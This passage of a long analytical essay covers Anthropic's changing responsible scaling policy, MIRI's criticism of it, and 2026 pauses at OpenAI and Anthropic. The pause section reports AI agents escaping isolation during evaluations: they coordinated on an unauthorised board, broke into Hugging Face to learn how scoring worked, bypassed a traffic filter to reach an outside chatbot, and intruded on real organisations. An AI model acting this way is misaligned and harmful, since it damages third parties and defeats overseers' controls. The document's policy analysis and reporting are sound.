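| Version | What Anthropic had to do | Could a rival's behaviour change this? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (from September 2023) | Pause training until the security was in place, and hold back the model until it met the conditions for release | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
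| 2 (from October 2024) | Find a stopgap that gave the same assurance. Failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of any model at least as capable | Yes, if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3 (from February 2026) | Publish an assessment of the risk and the reasons for going on. Delay only in certain situations that depend on rivals | Yes, it decides whether Anthropic has any duty to delay |

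In 2023 Anthropic announced that its scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if scaling got ahead of its safety work. It called the scheme an early attempt and said it would almost certainly have to correct course. Anthropic also measured the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, because otherwise every company could excuse its own models by pointing to the others. It wrote in a footnote that the catastrophic risk posed by other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

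Version 2 gave Anthropic more flexibility. If the company could not put the full safeguards in place at once, its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy could approve quicker measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network or switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects. Anthropic expected to need harsher steps only rarely. Only missing security measures would hold up training, so the company could keep training a model it could not yet release safely.

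Version 2 also revisited the question of rivals, again in a footnote. The clause applied if another developer passed a threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small, and it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

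Version 2.2, the last edition before the rewrite, still had the clause on page 13. On the first page of the summary, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. A reader could easily have misjudged how firm this commitment was.

Anthropic made two smaller changes shortly before it first used its ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model, because it had found that dangerous abilities don't fall into neat levels. Then, on 14 May, it decided that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the filters than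 from theft. Both reasons are plausible, but each time Anthropic relaxed a requirement just as it was about to matter.

Anthropic also reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic methods for getting a model to perform at its best, and that tests in one subject had not been designed around the sixfold safety margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Some of its remedies loosened the rules, for example by requiring tests every six months instead of every three. Counting a three-day delay as a failure suggests that Anthropic did not regard its policy as pure publicity, but outsiders could not tell how much the missing methods mattered.

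### What version 3 removed

Anthropic blamed the rewrite of its policy on ambiguous thresholds, safeguards too demanding for one company, and politics. It had hoped governments would see the danger by the time its models reached the higher levels, but they had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth. It could have defined those levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

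Anthropic's main argument was that if one company paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It was preparing for a possible conflict between its promise and its interests.

Anthropic removed both its commitment to pause and its commitment to protect its weights against theft by states once its models became capable enough. It now recommends that level of security for the whole industry but doesn't promise to reach it alone. It kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards.

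Anthropic also removed the threshold that its models were closest to crossing. Under version 2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from a model with the wrong goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the company replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

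Crossing the old line would not necessarily have stopped anything, although this looks bad. Anthropic already had the security that the line required, and it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for a definite answer on whether the model had crossed the line. But it did escape an obligation to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

### What Anthropic added

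Anthropic has replaced the promise with a requirement to publish much more about its plans and reasoning. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is a centralised record of all critical work on its models, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. Anthropic grades its own progress and doesn't regard the goals as hard commitments, though it says it will try not to lower a goal just because it failed to reach it. By April 2026 it had met two of them, one of which required it to launch ambitious security research projects but not to finish them.

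Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any model in internal use that poses significantly greater risks in certain areas than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic has to estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards, state whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

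Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the report covers a model above the new threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has blacked out so much of it that outsiders couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships there. They see a nearly complete text, and Anthropic asks them to publish their opinion within 30 days. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to ask for further reviews, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. A reviewer who found the risk unacceptable could say so publicly, but Anthropic could still carry on.

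### When Anthropic would still have to delay

An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the pause. Anthropic revised the policy four times between February and July 2026, and in version 3.4, effective 8 July, the appendix covers three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
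- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will match them, and delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard if the cost is similar, but it won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" is a demanding term. It means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed of progress would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

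In July Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other causes slowed it down by as much. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Suppose Anthropic had such a model and could not show that it was safe. It would have to delay, at least for a while, if its nearest rival were two years behind, but it would have no duty to delay if a careless rival were two months behind. The commitment is therefore strongest when there is the least pressure to break it. MIRI fears a close race that includes at least one reckless company, and in that case version 3 leaves the decision to Anthropic's leaders.

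Anthropic's original text of version 3.0 did not mention pausing in situations outside its appendix. After readers asked, the company clarified in April that it was free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it now writes in the appendix that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in those situations. Any company already has that freedom, so the new wording is a statement of intent.

### Karnofsky's defence

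Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, published a personal defence of it the day it came out. He had not been at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, and he now thought some of them had been badly designed. He had always regarded the 2023 policy as a first draft. Other big projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and he would have expected the same of a completely new way of managing risk.

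He had hoped that conditional promises would win broad support for slowing AI down when necessary, but political will for this had fallen well short. He considered this even stronger evidence against campaigning for an immediate pause, in which he had seen almost no interest, and he feared that asking for too much could do harm.

Some readers thought Karnofsky was treating politics as something that happened to Anthropic rather than something it could influence. One wanted Amodei to say in public that a pause was possible and desirable, and that companies were abandoning useful safeguards because of competition. Another was dismayed that Karnofsky gave only one sentence, two-thirds of the way through his post, to the point that these decisions can't be left to companies. A defender answered that the new policy was an attempt to bring in outside judges and legislation, since it sets out what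 the whole industry would need to do and shows where Anthropic falls short. Wasil had made much the same complaint as these readers in 2023.

Painter of METR had a mixed reaction to the rewrite, as did Williams and Freund at GovAI, whose first response was rather negative but who came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, in which case it would have fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the clause on rivals when the time came, which would have tempted it to understate its own contribution to the danger. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else, which they preferred.

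Williams and Freund still thought something had been lost, because if Anthropic had ever stopped work over a threshold, other companies and governments would have had good reason to believe the danger was real. A Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company goes ahead would not have the same effect. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and they feared that some would weaken theirs without adding new reporting. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was doing.

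They were less worried than other critics about the loss of the promise, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. That view is close to what Yudkowsky meant by "empty", but unlike him, they valued the rest of the policy.

### Had Anthropic promised?

Bensinger accused Anthropic of misleading people into thinking it had made a binding commitment. Anthropic says the policy was always a "living document", and Karnofsky pointed out that the company had always been able to revise it and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not follow similar rules. He conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

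One critic reported hearing from Anthropic employees, on more than a dozen occasions, that the responsible scaling policy bound the company. Several of these conversations were about an earlier dispute over whether Anthropic had broken a vaguer promise not to push forward the state of the art, and the employees offered the policy as the explicit commitment that outsiders could hold the company to. By this account, none of them said that it depended on other companies doing the same. Another critic wrote that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions.

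Karnofsky replied that he had seen many such claims but few details of who had promised what to whom. He added that he had always written about the policies as a route to regulation and had discussed escape clauses. In a report on if-then commitments, for instance, he had suggested wording that would let a company stop complying if someone who was not complying came close to building more capable models.

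The texts support each side for a different period. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy contained a clause of the kind Karnofsky describes, in its footnotes. The 2023 policy did not, unless a rival's recklessness counted as an extreme emergency, and Anthropic had expressly rejected the argument that other companies' dangerous models could excuse its own. The 2024 clause applied only if a rival had crossed a threshold or was about to. Under version 3, Anthropic may cross first in a close race.

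Revising a commitment is different from being free to revise it at any time for any reason. The critic who had spoken to the employees argued that nobody has committed to pausing under a condition if they can simply change the condition once it is met. This fairly describes any voluntary policy that a company's own board can amend. Christiano had noticed the problem in 2023, when he asked for someone independent to approve changes. Anthropic did at least make its change publicly and before it had an immediate need to.

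### Did Yudkowsky say so beforehand?

Yudkowsky's claim to have been right about the policy led to a separate argument about evidence. One reader who wanted to credit him looked for where he had called the policy empty before February 2026 and found no public record of it.

The closest passages the reader found were weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes company executives who persuade themselves that they must be first. MIRI's Technical Governance Team had argued that evaluations can't prove a model safe. Yudkowsky had also once listed, as a less dignified way to die, failing to test an AI continuously as it grew more capable. He asked whether anyone besides Anthropic would avoid this failure, which sounds more like faint praise. The reader argued that these texts present such policies as insufficient, and that an insufficient policy can still have some effect.

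Another participant remembered a long conversation between Yudkowsky and Anthropic staff at the 2024 LessOnline gathering, where he "pretty clearly made a bunch of predictions of this kind". More than thirty people had been in the room, and the participant thought several of them could confirm it. The reader accepted that those who had heard Yudkowsky should give him credit, but thought everyone else would have to rely on memories of a two-year-old conversation, with no record of his exact words or how confident he had been.

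Mikhail Samin had left a better record by publishing an argument on 29 November 2025, three months before the rewrite, that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. The reader called this the kind of written warning that entitles its author to say "I told you so".

Some of the 2023 critics can also claim to have been right, especially Habryka, who had doubted that the policy could ever stop Anthropic against its will. But he was not speaking for MIRI, and Soares's assessment in October 2023 was milder than "empty", since he welcomed the naming of conditions for a pause.

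A defender of Anthropic asked whether any critic had proposed clearer thresholds at the time that would have worked, and knew of none. One reply was that setting workable thresholds was the job of the people building the technology, and that they shouldn't go ahead if they couldn't do it. That is close to MIRI's view. The policy still had some substance, since the ASL-3 safeguards exist and Anthropic credits the policy with them. But Anthropic's list of the policy's successes doesn't include a pause, and in 2023 Hubinger and others had relied on the commitment to pause when they argued that such policies could replace campaigning for one.

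### OpenAI stops some of its work

The largest stops of 2026 were at OpenAI and followed a break-in by its own agents (AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves). Between 11 and 13 July, during an evaluation of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in late August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation was scored.

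On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI shut down the service that provided sealed-off software environments for training, and later restored it with restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the newest models it meant to release.

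On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattack, the top grade in its Preparedness Framework, and moved the model into more secure environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company was pausing some of its work on Astra but would eventually release it. Axios thought this might be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyberattack concerns.

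Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model at High, the second-highest grade, needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical, the highest, also needs them during development. So keeping Astra in more secure environments during development was roughly what the framework required, and OpenAI did this before it had reached a firm conclusion about the grade.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the highest grade of danger in the company's framework. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, in a version that refused advanced requests about cyberattacks. Only a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities. The Critical rating had delayed the model by a few weeks and restricted access to some of its abilities, but it had not prevented a release.

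The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run had bypassed an internet traffic filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

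Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, dating back to April. On 31 August it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

### Did the written policies cause these stops?

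The strongest evidence for the policies is the slowdown of Astra in August. OpenAI had named cyberattack as a danger years earlier and had set risk levels for it in advance, and when the evidence pointed to the top level, it restricted that model. This is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. But OpenAI's explanation of why it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" does not separate the several causes it gives, which include its rapid research progress, and the Hugging Face attack had happened less than a month earlier. The company might have tightened its controls that August regardless of what the framework required.

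The other stops at OpenAI look more like responses to accidents. In July the company shut down a service because agents had compromised it. In September it stopped a run because an agent had got around a barrier. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what the model tended to do, whereas thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. Almost any company would react if it found that its software had attacked another business. A scaling policy is meant to add a warning before the harm, but in July OpenAI learned of the problem from the harm itself.

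The connection is weaker still for Anthropic. Cyberattack was never one of its formal thresholds. Version 2 listed it for continuing assessment, and Williams and Freund noted that version 3 dropped it. The nearest threshold in version 3.4 concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage. For these, Anthropic's own plan as a company is to report on their abilities, its monitoring and the level of risk. Nothing in the appendix on competitors obviously applied to its situation in August either. Anthropic seems to have paused because its leaders thought they should.

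Karnofsky's side can take some comfort that a company without a promise to pause did pause. MIRI's side can answer that the written policy made little difference, and that people were protected by the judgement of managers who had already seen their systems break into someone else's.

These pauses were also narrow. The Next Web describes a chart OpenAI published of how it used its graphics processors, the chips that train its models. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, Astra-class models' use of these chips fell by 59.2%, while other models' use rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

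OpenAI presents this as a lesson in flexibility, because it could add controls without leaving its chips idle. One week's figures don't show whether the other models were also pushing the frontier forward. But if a company can move its computing power to other work within days, it loses much less by pausing one class of models than by halting altogether. Such pauses are therefore easier to repeat, but they do little to slow the company as a whole.

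## Does a safety-minded company make the outcome safer?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it thought a careful company could do more good inside the race than outside it. It was founded for much the same reason. In 2021 a group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and started a competitor, saying they would put safety first. MIRI's staff think this made the situation worse, while some other people who fear superintelligence think it helped. They disagree largely about what rivals and governments would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

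### Why Anthropic exists

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He called it fundamentally wrong to think of building AI as carrying a fixed chance of disaster. Since a sizable number of groups can build powerful AI, he concluded that a company making good choices could lower the risk from its rivals' models as well as its own.

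Amodei calls the intended mechanism a Race to the Top, in which rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes and have to match its good practices to hire the same people. He says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down what it was. After a few recruits have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

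In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz liked this story but worried slightly that rivals may overestimate how much recruits care, because people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices.

The safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published after Anthropic's are better evidence for the race to the top. California and New York later put the idea of such frameworks into law. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, credited it for this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But METR had worked out the idea and was also urging companies to adopt it, so it's hard to say how much of this would have happened without Anthropic.

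Anthropic's founders also wanted to study the dangers directly. "Core Views on AI Safety", an early statement of Anthropic's strategy, described the company's motto as "show, don't tell" and emphasised publishing a steady stream of safety research. One critic of the statement agreed that researchers benefit from access to the best models, but asked why this required Anthropic to push the frontier forward. The critic argued that a company slightly behind its rivals could still practise attacking models and test ways of controlling them.

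The last part of the case concerns authoritarian states. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei has written that China is several years behind the United States in making advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI will probably fall within those years. He therefore opposes selling China the chips. He has also said that he wishes the world had five to ten years before AGI. If China didn't get the chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and he was very confident that they could work it out. So he regards the export controls partly as a way to make a slowdown possible, though the American companies would still have to agree to slow down once China was out of contention.

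Amodei says his race to the top strategy works better for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also says it still works to some extent from behind, which weakens the case for being in front. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, concluded that spreading them was not worth making everyone race faster towards superintelligence.

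### The plan that outsiders infer

Amodei says that the Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argued that Anthropic's behaviour suggests a strategy much closer to that. On this account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It would then pause, use up its lead on alignment research, build a superintelligence, and gamble on a pivotal act, a single action that ends the danger from every other AI project.

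CA23, a LessWrong user, thinks this plan is deeply flawed but first makes a case for it. It is one of very few fully described plans for lasting safety, and it might be the best available if the risk of misalignment were negligible. Commercial success gives a company influence over policy. CA23 also thinks that Anthropic has probably made some competitors safer, and that its current models misbehave less in ordinary ways than OpenAI's. A more uncomfortable defence is that people today are not very moral, which might be a reason to let a company with good intentions gain power.

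The first and last of these points do not answer MIRI's criticism. Few complete plans exist, but that doesn't make this one likely to work, and a company that can't direct a superintelligence gains no power from building one. The points about policy and competitors are stronger because they could matter even if Anthropic never finished the plan.

CA23's first objection is practical. It expected Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time to use. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about AI risk for many years, defended a similar plan for more than one company in *Against SURA* (2026). He wanted people who worry about AI risk to work as hard as they could for a global pause. If governments failed to agree on one, he thought the companies that took alignment seriously should pause together for as long as their joint lead over the others lasted, and do alignment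 research with AI systems just short of superintelligence. He called this plan dangerous, but found it hard to think of a better one for a world that couldn't stop the race.

Mowshowitz replied, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He also thought his practical disagreement with Alexander was smaller than it looked, since Alexander still supported a global pause.

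In November 2026, Anthropic gave some evidence about its willingness to use a lead for safety work. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it postponed the first stage of training for its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards, while continuing smaller-scale research. Six weeks is longer than the lead CA23 thought Anthropic would have, but it is very short for anyone who thinks alignment might take generations.

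### Does another competitor speed up the race?

The first objection from MIRI's staff is that Anthropic has brought the danger closer. Bensinger, writing in a personal capacity, accused it of deliberately pursuing the most dangerous ability, AI that improves AI, in a way that might shorten the time remaining by years. He also accused it of misleading investors by telling them it would not accelerate progress.

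Accounts conflict on what Anthropic said in its early years about advancing the state of the art. One person reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. Another employee said it had been quite clear to them before joining that Anthropic would advance the state of the art.

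In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz went through a list of Anthropic's actions compiled by Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation. The list included a team designing the company's own chips, deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and heavy spending on speeding up its AI research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude now "leads" 26% of that research.

Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported California's law on frontier AI, filtered biological material very aggressively, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China, and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agreed that these steps had cost the company a lot, though he thought other considerations had forced several of them.

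Most of Amodei's examples show that Anthropic makes sacrifices to reduce the harm its own models do, while most of Calvin's concern how quickly the whole field moves. A company can reduce the harm from its own models and still speed up the field, and Amodei's admission that being ahead has this effect suggests that Anthropic does both.

Alexander accepts that the world would have had more time without Anthropic, and guesses a couple of years, but he thinks those years would have been pointless. In his view, governments and the public become alarmed because AI gets better, so slower progress would have delayed the alarm. He also thinks that without Anthropic the race would have been between OpenAI, Meta and xAI, none of which would have had a serious alignment team.

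Buck Shlegeris disputed much of this account, including Alexander's example of Ilya Sutskever, the former OpenAI chief scientist who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Another participant said that, as far as they knew, the company had published nothing on how it would advance alignment.

### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example can show when a careful company reduces the danger enough to justify leaving governments less time to act. Suppose that without a careful company, governments have a 20% chance of agreeing on a halt before anyone builds a superintelligence, and that a careless company builds it if they fail. Now suppose a careful company joins the race and has an even chance of building it first. The extra competition leaves governments less time, so the chance of a halt falls to 15%. For simplicity, assume that a halt removes the danger completely.

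If the careless company has a 20% chance of causing extinction, the total risk without the careful company is 80% of 20%, or 16%. If the careful company's chance is 5%, the two chances average 12.5%, and the total risk with both companies is 85% of that, or 10.6%.

| | Moderate risk: careless 20%, careful 5% | Near-certain risk: careless 95%, careful 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk without the careful company | 16% | 76% |
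| Total risk if the careful company joins | 10.6% | 78.6% |
| Total risk if it joins and its rivals copy its safeguards completely | 4.3% | 76.5% |
| Highest risk of its own at which joining still helps, if its rivals copy nothing | 17.6% | 83.8% |

In the moderate case, the careful company only has to get its own risk below 17.6%, about two and a half percentage points lower than its rival's. In the near-certain case, its risk has to be more than eleven points lower. Both are cuts of about an eighth. But if MIRI is right about alignment, ordinary care can't achieve even that, and a perfect race to the top would still leave the world slightly worse off than if the company had never joined.

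A faster race can also hurt alignment research by leaving less time for it. If this raised both companies' risks by a fifth in the moderate case, to 24% and 6%, the careful company would still lower the total risk by joining, from 16% to about 13%. But joining would now help only if the careful company kept its own risk below about 14%, well under its rival's 24%.

If Alexander is right that the lost years don't affect what governments do, the chance of a halt stays at 20%, and any reduction in risk makes the company worthwhile unless the lost time harms research. If the company's warnings instead raised the chance of a halt to 25%, the total in the near-certain case would fall from 76% to 69.4%. For someone with MIRI's estimates, a careful company is therefore useful mainly if it makes governments more likely to act. This is one reason MIRI's staff pay so much attention to what Anthropic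 says in public.

People who work on the problem disagree less about these inputs than one might expect. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* puts the chance that aligning superintelligence would need a pause of ten years or more at 15%. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, agreed that this question was a crux of their disagreement but put the chance at about 5%. The author said that at 5% it would be hard to know how to weigh the danger of losing control against catastrophic misuse by people. The author also suspected that Anthropic employees had biased reasons for thinking the risk was so low, but found it harder than expected to prove them wrong.

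### Safer than whom?

Bensinger says that defenders of Anthropic who compare it with OpenAI or xAI are judging it against too low a standard. He agrees that Anthropic looks very good beside an average company, which doesn't warn the public about its products unless the law requires it, and he thinks it is more candid than OpenAI. But he considers building a product that endangers everyone in the world an incredibly evil thing to do by default. He thinks a company that does this would need an extraordinary justification and would at least have to raise the loudest possible alarm.

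He takes this standard partly from engineering, where the people who build something have to show that it is safe. He wrote that no mature branch of engineering accepts a design on the grounds that nobody can prove it will kill a lot of people.

Soares set a somewhat different standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted on LessWrong as So8res. He said the companies' excuse is that they can't stop the race to superintelligence but can race more safely than their competitors, and he wasn't confident whether that made racing moral. But he thought that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also takes on an even greater one, to do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*".

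Comparing Anthropic with its rivals is the right way to decide whether the world would be better if Anthropic closed. The comparison can't answer the question MIRI's staff are asking, which is whether the world is acceptably safe with Anthropic in it. Soares's version of the criticism is harder for Anthropic to dismiss because it starts from the company's own belief that the race is dangerous and that Anthropic can't escape it alone. Anthropic can point to its legislative proposals and voluntary commitments, but Soares would ask whether they are everything it could do.

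### The OpenAI precedent

Bensinger remembers a similar argument about OpenAI. He wrote that when MIRI's staff privately expressed doubts about the new company, people told them it was crucial to support Sam Altman and Elon Musk's project because Hassabis was untrustworthy. Compared with a baseline of zero, OpenAI also looked like amazing progress. It was a nonprofit run by people who spoke openly about extinction, and it was short of money, so a donor who shared their concern could buy seats on its board. Bensinger calls Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster. He concluded that the people around the grantmaker were not good at distinguishing between a company that was slightly better than its rivals and one that was good enough to succeed.

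People founded OpenAI partly because they distrusted DeepMind, and others left OpenAI to found Anthropic, but all three companies are still racing. This history is fairly strong evidence that good intentions at the start don't keep a company careful. It also shows how careful companies can increase the number of companies in the race.

What happened at OpenAI is weaker evidence about how Anthropic will turn out, because Anthropic's founders had seen it. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI over safety, now leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Alexander counts the computing power Leike has there among the benefits of Anthropic's existence.

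Alexander also turned the argument against MIRI, blaming it for introducing DeepMind's founders to their first funders, getting Altman and Musk interested in AI, and making superintelligence sound exciting to investors. Bensinger replied that this story was a myth that spread because it was funny and suited Altman. He wrote that in his thirteen years at MIRI, the fear of saying anything that might speed up AI had been one of the most annoying constraints on his work. Shlegeris also thought Alexander's charge was quite unfair. If it were true, it would be a reason to blame MIRI but not a defence of Anthropic, because it would be another case of people who feared AI helping to accelerate it.

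### What does Anthropic tell governments?

Bensinger judges a company's candour by its average statement, giving more weight to those it tries hardest to publicise, and he thinks Anthropic does very badly by this standard. Amodei gave his estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" when an interviewer asked him for a number, and Bensinger thinks hardly anyone outside the field knows what the phrase means. Anthropic has never put an urgent warning on its front page. In testimony to lawmakers, Amodei referred to the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks and suggested that governments approach them by practising on more immediate ones. Bensinger found this indefensible from someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

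In a more recent example from Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back.

In a television interview in September 2026, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares complained that Amodei changed the subject by insisting that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this description of his views almost immediately.

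Alexander thinks this picture leaves out a lot. Amodei has warned in writing that it would be absurd to shrug off the danger, and said that he wanted to "jolt people awake". Karnofsky has said publicly that he would probably pause AI development if everyone thought as he did. Bensinger agrees that such statements exist but says people have to dig for them. Neither man has measured what Anthropic says on average, and Bensinger, a critic of the company, chose the examples he relies on. Still, his standard is sensible, because lawmakers are much more likely to remember what a chief executive says in a hearing than a paragraph near the end of a very long essay.

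### "The Adolescence of Technology"

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published the roughly 20,000-word essay that both sides were quoting. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2026), called it a must-read, though more for its remedies than its warnings. The essay's title comes from the film *Contact*, in which a scientist says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence.

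Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away. By this he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working by itself for indefinite periods, with many copies running at once. He asked readers to avoid "doomerism" and acknowledge uncertainty when discussing the risks, and to intervene "as surgically as possible", since government action can destroy economic value and coerce people who may be right to doubt the danger.

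He used "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable, which he called false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He blamed a political backlash against AI safety on people who used sensational language and demanded extreme action without enough evidence. He named nobody, but Bensinger took the passage to be about Yudkowsky and Soares.

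Amodei's definition doesn't fit Soares well. Soares has said that extinction is not inevitable and that governments can prevent it, and MIRI's whole strategy since 2024 assumes that they might. The definition fits Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" essay somewhat better. The phrase "quasi-religious" doesn't identify an error in MIRI's argument. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz thought Amodei used it to lower the status of people who were more worried than Amodei was. Mowshowitz blamed the backlash mainly on economic and political interests that had organised against regulation. He otherwise thought Amodei's essay was good in many respects, and thought slightly better of Anthropic after reading it.

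Readers on LessWrong also argued about a passage in which Amodei attributed to pessimists a hidden assumption that AI systems would monomaniacally pursue a single narrow goal. One commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology* said that this was a carefully argued conclusion, not a hidden assumption. Another reader said they would have had more sympathy for Yudkowsky's complaints about straw men if they had not just read one of his own essays about people who disagree with him.

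Ryan Greenblatt's objection was more serious for Anthropic because it did not depend on how Amodei had treated MIRI. He agreed that some people discuss extreme risk in sensational ways, but did not want readers to confuse them with everyone who thinks the risk is very high. He thought Amodei had strongly implied that Anthropic could build powerful AI at a reasonable level of risk if it were in the lead with a little time to spare. Greenblatt didn't believe this and expected that many of Anthropic's safety staff didn't either. He also wanted Amodei to distinguish what a reasonable government should do from what he thought governments were likely to do.

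That distinction matters for anyone reading the essay as advice. If Amodei recommends modest measures because he thinks they are enough, a politician can adopt them and feel safe, but if he recommends them because he expects nothing better, the politician ought to do much more.

### The argument of April 2026

The quarrel came to a head on X in April 2026, after someone asked Bensinger what effective altruists had done wrong about AI risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use money and careers to do as much good as possible, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is its largest funder. Bensinger answered that it had been a major early source of money and talent for two of the leading AI companies, and that it had spread bad habits of thought. He attributed three views to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people":

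- AI will soon be vastly superhuman, but good scientists should worry only about risks that they can already see.
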